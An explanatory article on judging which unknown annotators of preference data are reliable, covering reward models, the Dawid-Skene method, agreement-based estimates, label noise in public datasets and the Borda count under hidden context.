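# Inferring which unknown annotators are reliable from what a model already knows

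## The problem of training on labels from unknown annotators

Developers of language models collect human judgements of their models' answers and use them as training data. The people or systems that supply these labels, called annotators, differ in skill, and a finished dataset often doesn't show who supplied each label. Inferring annotator reliability means working out whose labels to trust. The labels themselves provide some evidence. A pretrained language model may provide more, because it has already learned many facts and may be able to identify which of two answers is true.

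Suppose a company wants its chatbot to get facts right. It writes 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers, and hires ten annotators to mark the more accurate answer. Each annotator initially labels a different 1,000 questions. Three of them know the subject and are right 95% of the time. The other seven are right 60% of the time, not much better than chance. The company then deletes the annotators' names and gives an engineer the 10,000 labels, about 7,050 of which are correct.

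The numbers are invented, but mixed pools of annotators are common because budgets are limited. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of how practitioners run annotation projects, seven participants reported that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly, although practitioners regarded experts as the gold standard.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Each row of the engineer's file is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. In one row, the prompt is "When did the Suez Canal open?" The first answer correctly gives 1869. The second gives 1859, the year digging began, and adds a confident sentence about Ferdinand de Lesseps. An annotator who doesn't know the date may well prefer the second answer.

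The engineer wants to turn these pairs into a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly, so the chatbot tends to pick up the reward model's mistakes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. The engineer takes a pretrained language model and adds a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number. Call that number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, then gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

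$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

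where $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. Suppose the reward model currently scores 1869 two points above 1859. If the label agrees, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes little. If a non-expert chose 1859, the loss is about 2.13, and training pulls the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

The loss formula has no term for the person who chose the label, so an expert's label and a guess enter it in the same way.

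### Reliability and latent knowledge

An annotator's reliability is the probability that their label is correct, on questions that have a correct answer. When there are two possible answers, a reliability of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. An annotator whose reliability is well below 0.5 is still informative, provided someone detects this and reverses the labels.

The restriction to questions with a correct answer excludes some of what annotators do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or decide how a system should behave, with authority as representatives of the public. Reliability in the sense used here applies only to the second role, and only when the evidence is about how things are. Annotators who extend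 the designers' judgement can also be wrong, but their errors are about the designers, and a model's factual knowledge of, say, the Suez Canal does not help identify them. When annotators have the authority to decide, there is no independent answer for them to get wrong.

Latent knowledge is information a model holds internally, whether or not its outputs express it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured it using pairs of answers that resemble preference pairs. For each question, they collected correct answers and plausible wrong ones, scored them all, and calculated the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. External scores used the probabilities the model assigns to words, which are observable from outside the model, while the internal score used its hidden states, or intermediate computations. Across roughly 1,700 questions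 about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the internal score ranked more pairs correctly than any external score in all three models tested. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

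These were small open models of seven to nine billion parameters, and Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier that produced the internal score on about 2,000 questions with known answers. The engineer in the running case has no such answer key. The engineer needs a truth estimate, which is the probability that an answer is correct or is the better of two, drawn from the model without using the annotators' labels. Methods for getting one range from asking the model directly to reading its hidden states.

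### How much of the identity is missing

"The names are gone" can describe quite different files.

The problem is mildest when the labels are linked, meaning that each one carries a letter or random number identifying its annotator. The engineer then knows which 1,000 labels came from annotator A, but not whether A is an expert. Researchers often have linked labels. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) assembled eight public datasets with anonymous annotators and a code for each annotator. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting linked labels from ordinary chatbot users. The developer shows each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model, tracks the user's choices over time, and infers how attentive the user is from how often they choose the stronger model's answer.

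Sometimes the annotator codes are missing but the data still contains clues about who gave which labels. Annotators may have worked through a queue, so neighbouring rows may come from one person, and a delivery batch may come from one agency or one week's staff. If the annotators had to explain their choices, their writing style may help identify them. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a profile of one annotator, in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, who chooses "neutral" whenever information is missing and writes terse explanations with phrases like "No info". Such clues support a guess about which labels belong together, but a wrong guess can mix an expert's labels with a non-expert's, and there is no writing style to compare when the annotators only clicked a button.

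Pooled labels don't show who gave which label, so they provide no basis for judging which annotators are reliable. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a preference dataset as a list of triplets (prompt, chosen answer, rejected answer), with no field for the annotator. Some public data comes close to this. According to *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), the widely used HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores without annotator identity.

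Experts are much easier to identify when the engineer knows which labels came from the same annotator. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an expert gave a particular label. If the engineer looks up the true answer and finds that the label is correct, that chance rises only to about 40%, because non-experts are right most of the time too. Now suppose the engineer checks twenty labels from one annotator. An expert will get about 19 right and a non-expert about 12, so the score leaves little doubt about whether the annotator is an expert. A pooled file doesn't show which labels share an annotator, so the engineer can't combine checks in this way.

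### Three different aims

"Finding the good data" can mean finding the reliable annotators, finding the correct labels, or getting a reward model that follows the truth, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

Of the three experts' 3,000 labels, about 2,850 are correct. The seven non-experts supplied 4,200 correct labels. An engineer who identifies the experts perfectly and keeps only their labels gets a much cleaner dataset but loses about 60% of the correct labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats the annotators' reliability and the true preference on each comparison as separate unknowns and estimates them jointly.

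The link between correct labels and a truthful reward model is even looser. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether an answer is true. Trained on the experts alone, it would score true answers about 2.9 points above false ones, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives the true answer a 95% chance of being preferred. Trained on the whole file, with 29.5% of the labels wrong, it would still score every true answer above every false one, but by about 0.9 points. Real reward models also detect many other things, such as length, confidence and tone. If the non-experts' errors follow one of those, training can teach the reward model to score answers on it.

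Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how easily the damage from wrong labels can be detected. Wu trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps instead of a random 30%, the reward signal nearly vanished. With half of the labels swapped at random, which left no preference to learn, longer answers still scored higher. Both models are small by current standards and the larger one held up better, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other models. But an engineer who watches only pairwise accuracy could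 miss a large change in the reward signal.

### How doubtful preference labels are

Estimates of label quality vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags probable labelling errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Nobody checked the flags by hand, and the highest figures are doubtful as error rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, and notes that at 50% the labels are pure noise and no model can learn from them. Many of the flags probably mark close calls and matters of taste rather than errors.

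Other evidence also suggests that HH-RLHF's labels are unreliable. Yeh and colleagues found that over a quarter of them agreed with at most three of eight strong reward models. Wu's 50 human participants agreed with the labels 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On some trials, Wu asked participants to justify their choice but showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many defended the rejected answer.

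Other studies show how much labels depend on who gives them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports diverging preferences on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. Jha looked at the MultiPref pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two screened experts did too, and found that the two groups still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from ratings of harmfulness flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

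These numbers mix mistakes with honest differences of taste, so none of them is an error rate on factual questions. The two experts on a MultiPref item gave different labels half the time, so "expert" does not mean "reliable". The evidence on factual errors is more indirect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) fitted annotators' overall scores to the specific errors in each text and found that factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, argues that reward models overvalue length and agreement with the user, and undervalue factual correctness, largely because of gaps in annotators' knowledge and other limits on their judgement.

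The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists "systematic human error" among the problems it wants researchers to solve. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda considers a model trained on the preferences of human judges, and names limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots as sources of error. It assumes that the quality of each output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it right away, and that the model knows more about the task than the judges do. The problem is how to train the model to produce good outputs when the judges can't always recognize them. Random errors tend to cancel out as data grows, but when errors are systematic, as when judges share a misconception, more labels reinforce them. One remedy AISI suggests studying is to give less weight to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. That requires knowing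 which judge gave each label and how confident each judge was, and the engineer's file records neither.

### The central question

Suppose each of the ten annotators has a fixed but unknown reliability, and the model estimates the truth for every pair without having seen any labels. The question is whether these estimates can identify the most reliable subset of annotators. With linked labels, success means ranking the three experts highest. With pooled labels, the engineer can't select annotators, and the closest substitute is to select a subset of labels that contains more of the experts' work than a random subset of the same size would.

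The engineer still needs the annotators if the experts among them can answer questions that the model can't. If the model could answer everything the experts can, the engineer could train on its estimates of the truth instead of the annotators' labels. But an expert may know about both the Suez Canal and an obscure treaty, while the model can answer questions only about the canal. The engineer could then use the questions the model can answer to learn which annotators are reliable, and rely on those annotators for the rest. This plan assumes that an annotator who is reliable on the first kind of question is also reliable on the second, and nothing in the file guarantees that.

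It also assumes that the model and the weaker annotators don't make the same mistakes. If the model and the seven non-experts all believe the canal opened in 1859, the experts will look unreliable. Such shared errors are a real possibility. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on the items where a model gave consistent verdicts. The difference is modest, and on Jha's main pre-registered measure it shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, with two of the three intervals touching zero. These judgments also concerned general preference rather than factual truth. Jha could not explain the difference but guesses, without having tested it, that developers may have tuned the models on labels from paid crowdworkers.

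## What the labels alone reveal about reliability

Without the model, the labels in the engineer's file reveal nothing about which annotators are reliable, and restoring the annotators' codes wouldn't help. Each annotator labelled a different 1,000 questions, so no question has two labels to compare. If the company shuffled the order of the answers, experts and non-experts will both have picked the first answer about half the time, so that rate wouldn't distinguish them either.

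Suppose the company pays for a second batch, in which all ten annotators label the same 1,000 questions and every label carries its annotator's code. This batch also contains 10,000 labels, so it costs as much as the first. It covers only a tenth as many questions, but the company can now see who agrees with whom.

### The Dawid-Skene method

The simplest way to use overlapping labels is a majority vote, which counts every annotator's label equally. Suppose three annotators answer the Suez Canal question. One of them, who is right 90% of the time, picks 1869. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, pick 1859 and win the vote.

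Knowing the reliabilities reverses the result. If 1869 is correct, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If 1859 is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both answers were equally likely before the votes, the posterior probability of 1869 (its probability given the votes) is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

Bonald and Combes (2016) prove in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* that the best rule for independent annotators of known reliability is a weighted vote that gives an annotator with reliability $p$ the weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20 and a reliability of 0.6 gives 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one. An annotator who guesses at random gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts toward the answer they rejected.

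The engineer doesn't know the reliabilities, though. If the true answers were known, the engineer could find the reliabilities by counting each annotator's errors, and if the reliabilities were known, the weighted vote would give good estimates of the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both when neither is known. In their medical setting, several observers may record the same fact about a patient whose true state nobody knows.

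Their method gives each annotator an error table, with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each label. Each entry is the probability that the annotator gives that label when that answer is true. With two answers, the table can show that an annotator is right 90% of the time when the first answer is better but only 50% of the time when the second is, perhaps because they click the first when in doubt. An annotator without such a habit is equally reliable in both rows, so one number describes their reliability.

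The calculation begins with a guess, for instance that every annotator is right 70% of the time, and then alternates between two steps. Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues (2026), in *Label Curation Using Agentic AI*, write them out. The first step estimates the true answers from the current error tables. For question $i$, the probability that answer $k$ is true is

$$w_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_a \Theta^{(a)}_{k,\,\ell_i^{(a)}}}{\sum_{k'} \pi_{k'} \prod_a \Theta^{(a)}_{k',\,\ell_i^{(a)}}}$$

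where $\pi_k$ is the share of questions on which answer $k$ is true, $\ell_i^{(a)}$ is the label that annotator $a$ gave, and $\Theta^{(a)}$ is that annotator's error table. This is the calculation that gave 0.8 for the Suez Canal. The second step treats these probabilities as fractional true answers and recounts each annotator's errors:

$$\Theta^{(a)}_{k,l} = \frac{\sum_i w_{ik}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\ell_i^{(a)} = l\big]}{\sum_i w_{ik}}$$

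It also updates $\pi_k$ to the average of $w_{ik}$ over all questions. The first step then uses the new tables, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this method expectation-maximization, or EM.

The method can separate annotators even if it starts by treating them as equals. Suppose an expert has an accuracy of 0.95, two non-experts each have an accuracy of 0.6, and their labels on 1,000 questions fall exactly in the expected proportions. All three agree on 350 questions, the expert disagrees with both non-experts on 170, and each non-expert is the odd one out on 240. If the method starts by assuming that everyone's accuracy is 0.7, a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.93 and a two-to-one majority with probability 0.7. Re-estimating the accuracies from these probabilities gives 0.71 for the expert and 0.68 for each non-expert. The expert's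 estimate is higher only because they are the odd one out less often. Their vote therefore gets more weight in the next round, which widens the gap. After five rounds, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.66.

Progress then slows sharply. The expert's estimate needs well over 100 rounds to pass 0.9 as it approaches 0.95, so an engineer who stops when the numbers seem to have settled will underrate the expert. The extra rounds take little computing time, and the estimate would converge faster with more annotators per question. The rounds are worth running because a majority vote of these three annotators is right on 81.6% of questions, while a vote with the correct weights follows the expert and is right on 95%.

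Each round of EM makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the process can stop at a solution that is better only than those close to it, as Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) point out in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*. EM is therefore less sure than Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure" suggests, and running it from several different starting guesses is a sensible precaution.

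Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on AI annotators. They had off-the-shelf models classify images and videos in four public datasets, estimated each model's reliability from the labels alone, and then compared the estimates with the models' actual accuracy. On bird photographs, they added an artificial annotator who was right 60% of the time, and the method estimated its accuracy at 58.6%. For the weakest video model, the estimate was 6.5% and the actual accuracy was 5.8%. The method's combined labels were 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote.

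The estimates were worst on a set of relabelled ImageNet photographs, where they were 7 to 12 points too high for three of the four annotators (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini and Grok 2). One plausible reason is that strong models misread some of the same pictures, and the method can't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Errors were also easier to detect in these tasks than in labelling preference pairs, where there are only two answers and two annotators who are both wrong always agree. With 17 to 101 categories to choose from, they will often choose different wrong answers, and the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong.

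### How agreement among three annotators determines their reliabilities

For questions with two answers, a short piece of algebra shows where the information comes from. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that annotators 1 and 2 agree is

$$q_{12} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Now rescale each reliability to $u = 2p - 1$, so that a perfect annotator has $u = 1$ and a guesser has $u = 0$, and rescale the agreement rate in the same way, to $c_{12} = 2q_{12} - 1$. The equation then becomes

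$$c_{12} = u_1 u_2$$

The engineer can measure $c_{12}$ but can't split it into its two factors. Two annotators who agree on 68% of questions may both have a reliability of 0.8, or one may be at 0.95 and the other at 0.7. A third annotator supplies two more equations, $c_{13} = u_1 u_3$ and $c_{23} = u_2 u_3$. Multiplying the two that contain $u_1$ and dividing by the one that doesn't gives

$$u_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

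The expert agrees with each non-expert on 59% of questions, and the two non-experts agree with each other on 52%. So $c_{12} = c_{13} = 0.18$ and $c_{23} = 0.04$. The formula gives $u_1^2 = 0.81$, so $u_1 = 0.9$ and the expert's reliability is 0.95. This one-line calculation requires no known answers and replaces EM's hundreds of rounds. A language model could replace one of the three annotators, provided its errors were independent of those of the other two.

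The formula is exact only when the agreement rates are exact. On 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the non-experts' 52% agreement rate by about 1.6 percentage points either way. At 53.6%, the expert's estimated reliability drops to 0.84, and at 50.4% the formula gives 1.5, which is impossible. The estimate varies this much because the formula's denominator is small when the two non-experts are nearly guessing, and their labels then reveal little about anyone else's skill. In the full batch, the engineer can judge each expert against the other two experts, who agree with each other 90.5% of the time. A chance fluctuation in that rate moves the estimate by less than a percentage point.

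Bonald and Combes built their algorithm around this observation. For each annotator, it picks the pair of other annotators whose agreement is furthest from chance and applies the formula to them. Bonald and Combes also proved that, in the hardest cases, the number of questions any method needs grows with the inverse fourth power of a quantity that measures how informative the best available pair is. That quantity is 0.2 if an expert has only two non-experts for comparison and 0.9 if the other two experts are available, so the guarantee requires about 400 times as many questions in the first case. The guarantee also requires 100 times as many questions if each annotator labels only a random tenth of them, because any two annotators then share about one question in a hundred.

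An estimate should therefore come with a margin of error. Joglekar and colleagues point out that an annotator who got one of three answers wrong and an annotator who got ten of thirty wrong have the same estimated error rate, but only the second record gives much reason to doubt the annotator. They derive confidence intervals for the three-annotator formula, including for cases when the annotators share only some questions. In simulations with three annotators, 100 questions and error rates between 10% and 30%, even 50% confidence intervals were about 7 percentage points wide.

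More data does not fix a failure of the independence assumption. Suppose the two non-experts look up every answer on the same bad website, so that they always agree. Each is still right 60% of the time and still agrees with the expert on 59% of questions. But their agreement rate $c_{23}$ is now 1, so the formula gives the expert a reliability of 0.59 and the two non-experts a reliability of 1. Real cases are milder. Joglekar and colleagues note that people's errors are correlated because everyone does worse on hard questions, but they still found their intervals useful on real data. Shared sources are more worrying. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2013) gives the example of the obituary of Steve Jobs that spread while he was still alive. Annotators who had all read it would have agreed on a wrong answer.

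### Truth and error can change places

The formula gives $u_1^2$, so $u_1$ could be positive or negative. If 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 fit the agreement rates, then −0.9, −0.2 and −0.2 fit them equally well, because each rate depends on the product of two of these numbers and the minus signs cancel.

In the second solution, every answer that was true in the first is false. The expert is right 5% of the time and the non-experts 40%, but the labels, and so the rates of agreement between annotators, are the same. The Dawid-Skene method has the same ambiguity, because swapping the two answers on every question, and the rows of every error table to match, leaves the labels equally probable. The solution EM finds depends on where it starts. If it starts with every annotator's accuracy above 0.5, it will normally infer answers that agree with most of the annotators. If it starts with every accuracy at exactly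 0.5 and both answers equally common, its estimates never change.

To choose between the two solutions, the engineer has to assume something they can't confirm from the labels. Joglekar and colleagues assume that every annotator is right more than half the time. Bonald and Combes assume less, requiring only that at least three annotators do not guess and that the average of $u$ across all annotators is positive. Under those conditions there is exactly one solution.

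A positive average is a reasonable assumption for a batch of general-knowledge questions, but it can fail on a single topic. If most of the annotators have the same wrong idea about which vitamins prevent colds, they may average 0.8 overall but 0.3 on that topic. An engineer who runs the method on the vitamin questions alone will then mistake wrong answers for right ones and right answers for wrong ones.

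Even when the average is positive, it may be so close to zero that the data barely shows which annotators are reliable. Bonald and Combes construct a hard case in which two annotators are usually right, two others are wrong equally often, and everyone else does only slightly better than chance. Swapping the two pairs hardly changes the pattern of agreement, so only the near-guessers' labels can distinguish them. A trusted set, meaning a few items with independently checked answers, would resolve this. If one pair is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, a handful of checked items is enough to show which is which.

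### What disappears with the links

All of this depends on the codes. Without them, even an engineer who knows every true answer can learn only the average reliability.

In one crowd of annotators, everyone has a reliability of 0.7. In a second, half the people are at 0.9 and half are at 0.5. In a third, 40% never make a mistake and 60% guess. If each label in a pooled file comes from a person drawn at random from a large crowd, a label from the second crowd is correct with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7, and a label from the third with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Because each label comes from a separate draw, the probability of any sequence of correct and incorrect labels is the same product of 0.7s and 0.3s for all three crowds. No statistical method can therefore tell the crowds apart, however long the file is.

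Linking the labels in pairs is enough to separate them. For two labels from the same person, the probabilities are:

| Two labels from one annotator | Everyone at 0.7 | Half at 0.9, half at 0.5 | 40% perfect, 60% guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| One correct, one wrong | 42% | 34% | 30% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 13% | 15% |

A person who got one answer right is more likely to be reliable, and so more likely to get the next one right. The chance that two labels from the same person are both correct equals the square of the crowd's average reliability plus the variance of reliability across the crowd. Such pairs therefore show how much reliability varies, and a few hundred are enough to tell the first two crowds in the table apart.

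Because crowd workers are anonymous, Vempaty and colleagues treat each worker as a random draw from the crowd rather than trying to estimate anyone's reliability. They prove that when workers answer independently, the expected error rate of the combined answer depends only on the crowd's average reliability, so one crowd outperforms another exactly when its average is higher. For someone who can only count anonymous votes, experts help only by raising that average.

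A small exception arises when all ten annotators label every question and the company then deletes the codes. The number of correct labels per question then varies a little less for a mixed group than for a uniform one. The variance is 1.7 for five annotators with accuracy 0.9 and five with accuracy 0.5, compared with 2.1 for ten with accuracy 0.7. The engineer could infer that the group is mixed, but still couldn't tell which annotator gave which label.

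Without the true answers, a pooled file with one label per question doesn't reveal even the annotators' average reliability. A second anonymous label on each question would narrow the average to two possible values. In each of the three crowds, two random annotators agree 58% of the time, which corresponds to an average reliability of 0.7, or of 0.3 if labels are wrong more often than right. The engineer's original file has one label per question and no annotator codes, so any further progress has to come from the content of the questions and answers.

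### When disagreement is not error

The Dawid-Skene method infers a correct label for every question, even when no label is correct. Suppose the ten annotators compare short answers with long ones. Seven prefer short answers and choose them 90% of the time, and three prefer long answers just as strongly. Their labels are indistinguishable from those of seven annotators with a reliability of 0.9 and three with a reliability of 0.1. The method will give the three a negative weight, so it will count each of their votes for a long answer as evidence for the short one.

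Disagreement may also come from people who hold no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a hundred-point scale. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator probably had no opinion to report. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three separate times, at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out at the time, such as when rating a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

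Repeated questions of this kind give the engineer another test that needs only linked labels and works even when no two annotators share a question. On a factual pair, an annotator who reverses their choice must have been wrong once. Someone who reverses 30% of their choices on a second showing is therefore wrong on at least 15% of the labels from the two showings combined. The test can't detect stable mistakes, because a person who firmly believes the answer is 1859 will choose it every time. It also misses differences in interpretation. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, annotators each apply the word "helpful" consistently, but one takes it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

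Removing inconsistent annotators flips many majority verdicts on harmfulness and also raises the average harm rating. In PluriHarms, the dataset behind those verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. A developer who kept only the consistent half would end up with a stricter standard of harm, perhaps unintentionally. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

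### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats errors, tastes and whims together as hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. In pooled data, hidden context includes the annotator's identity. It also includes the day of the week, if that affects people's choices, and the question the annotator was trying to answer, if some judged helpfulness and others judged safety.

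They then work out what ordinary preference learning does with such data. Assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss then ranks the answers by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other answers:

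$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers, and an answer counts as winning half the time against itself, which doesn't affect the ranking.

The Borda count can put a false answer first even when most annotators know the truth. Suppose there are three answers to the Suez Canal question. The first gives 1869, the second gives 1859 and adds an accurate sentence about de Lesseps, and the third gives only 1859. 60% of the annotators know the date is 1869, so they rank the first answer highest, then the second because of its accurate detail, then the third. The other 40% believe the date is 1859 and rank the second answer highest, then the third, then the first. The Borda count then puts the second answer first.

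| Answer | Wins against 1869 | Wins against detailed 1859 | Wins against bare 1859 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed 1859 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Bare 1859 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the true answer, 1869, to each rival, yet the reward model scores the detailed falsehood highest because everyone prefers it to the bare answer. If the bare answer were not in the data, 1869 would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that learned scores can rank answers wrongly even when the majority favours the better answer in every comparison.

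If the 40% guessed at random instead of believing in 1859, the true answer would win 80% of its comparisons, the detailed falsehood 50% and the bare one 20%, so the order would be right. More generally, another of the paper's theorems shows that preference learning still recovers the correct order if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer.

The Borda count also does not account for how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' preferences. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This spares the majority a slight annoyance but deprives the minority of information they depend on. The paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the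 answer with the highest average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, because comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

Another problem known from voting theory is that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who know the date claimed to prefer the bare falsehood to the detailed one, the detailed version would drop to 40% and the correct answer, 1869, would come first.

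### Detecting a mixture

The same paper proposes distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler of two versions, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and the loss for a comparison in which $a$ beat $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

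where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over a set of fixed, evenly spaced scores.

The three Suez answers show how this detects a mixture. The true answer wins 60% of the time against each falsehood, even though the detailed falsehood always beats the bare one. No set of single scores can produce that pattern, because the true answer would then win more often against the weaker falsehood. A wide range of scores for the true answer and narrow ranges for the other two can produce it. The wide range shows that annotators disagree about the true answer in particular.

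Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. The rest comes from hidden context. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the version with means and standard deviations, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when they combined the two and hid which was which. In the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. No fixed threshold identifies a mixture, because 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other. Values of $r^2$ can therefore be compared only within a version.

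The ranges can also be used to make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful response. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The new models initially did worse, at 30% to 32%. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, which penalizes contested answers, the rate fell to 13% for the version with fixed scores and 20% for the other. This scoring also reduced accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons by about two percentage points.

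The method has two limits for an engineer who wants to find reliable annotators. First, a wide range shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who is right. The true date of the canal and a joke that divides its audience would both get a wide range. Second, the method can't recover information that the pooled labels don't contain. If each annotator's reliability is the same on every question, a uniform crowd and a mixed crowd with the same average reliability produce identical comparisons, so the reward model will learn identical ranges from them. The method can detect a mixture only when the two groups differ more about some answers than others.

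### Whose labels an engineer may discount

Whether a developer should discount a label at all depends on why it asked for the label. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) and works out what each implies for how a developer selects, checks and combines annotators.

When annotators supply evidence about facts, the developer should choose them for their expertise and may exclude people who lack it. Agreement between annotators is a sensible check here, because people who track the same fact should converge on it. The Dawid-Skene method is therefore well suited to factual labels, as are training methods that build on it, such as reliability-guided preference optimization. It gives less influence to annotators who are more often wrong, and someone who is often wrong about dates cannot reasonably object if their labels on dates count for less.

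When annotators have authority, they speak for the public, which they can do only if the developer selects them at random or in some other representative way. Coyne argues that neither agreement between annotators nor a list of approved answers is a suitable check on annotators in this role. Removing people who disagree with the others, or with the designers, makes the group unrepresentative, so it can no longer speak for the public. If three in ten annotators prefer long answers or find a joke offensive, their labels reflect a minority view rather than noise.

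In an intermediate case, annotators may be evidence about what a community thinks, as when a developer wants to know whether people find a phrase offensive. The correct answer is then a distribution of opinions. If 30% of the community objects, a method that combines the labels into one verdict discards that percentage. Coyne recommends keeping the percentages and, again, not using agreement as a measure of quality.

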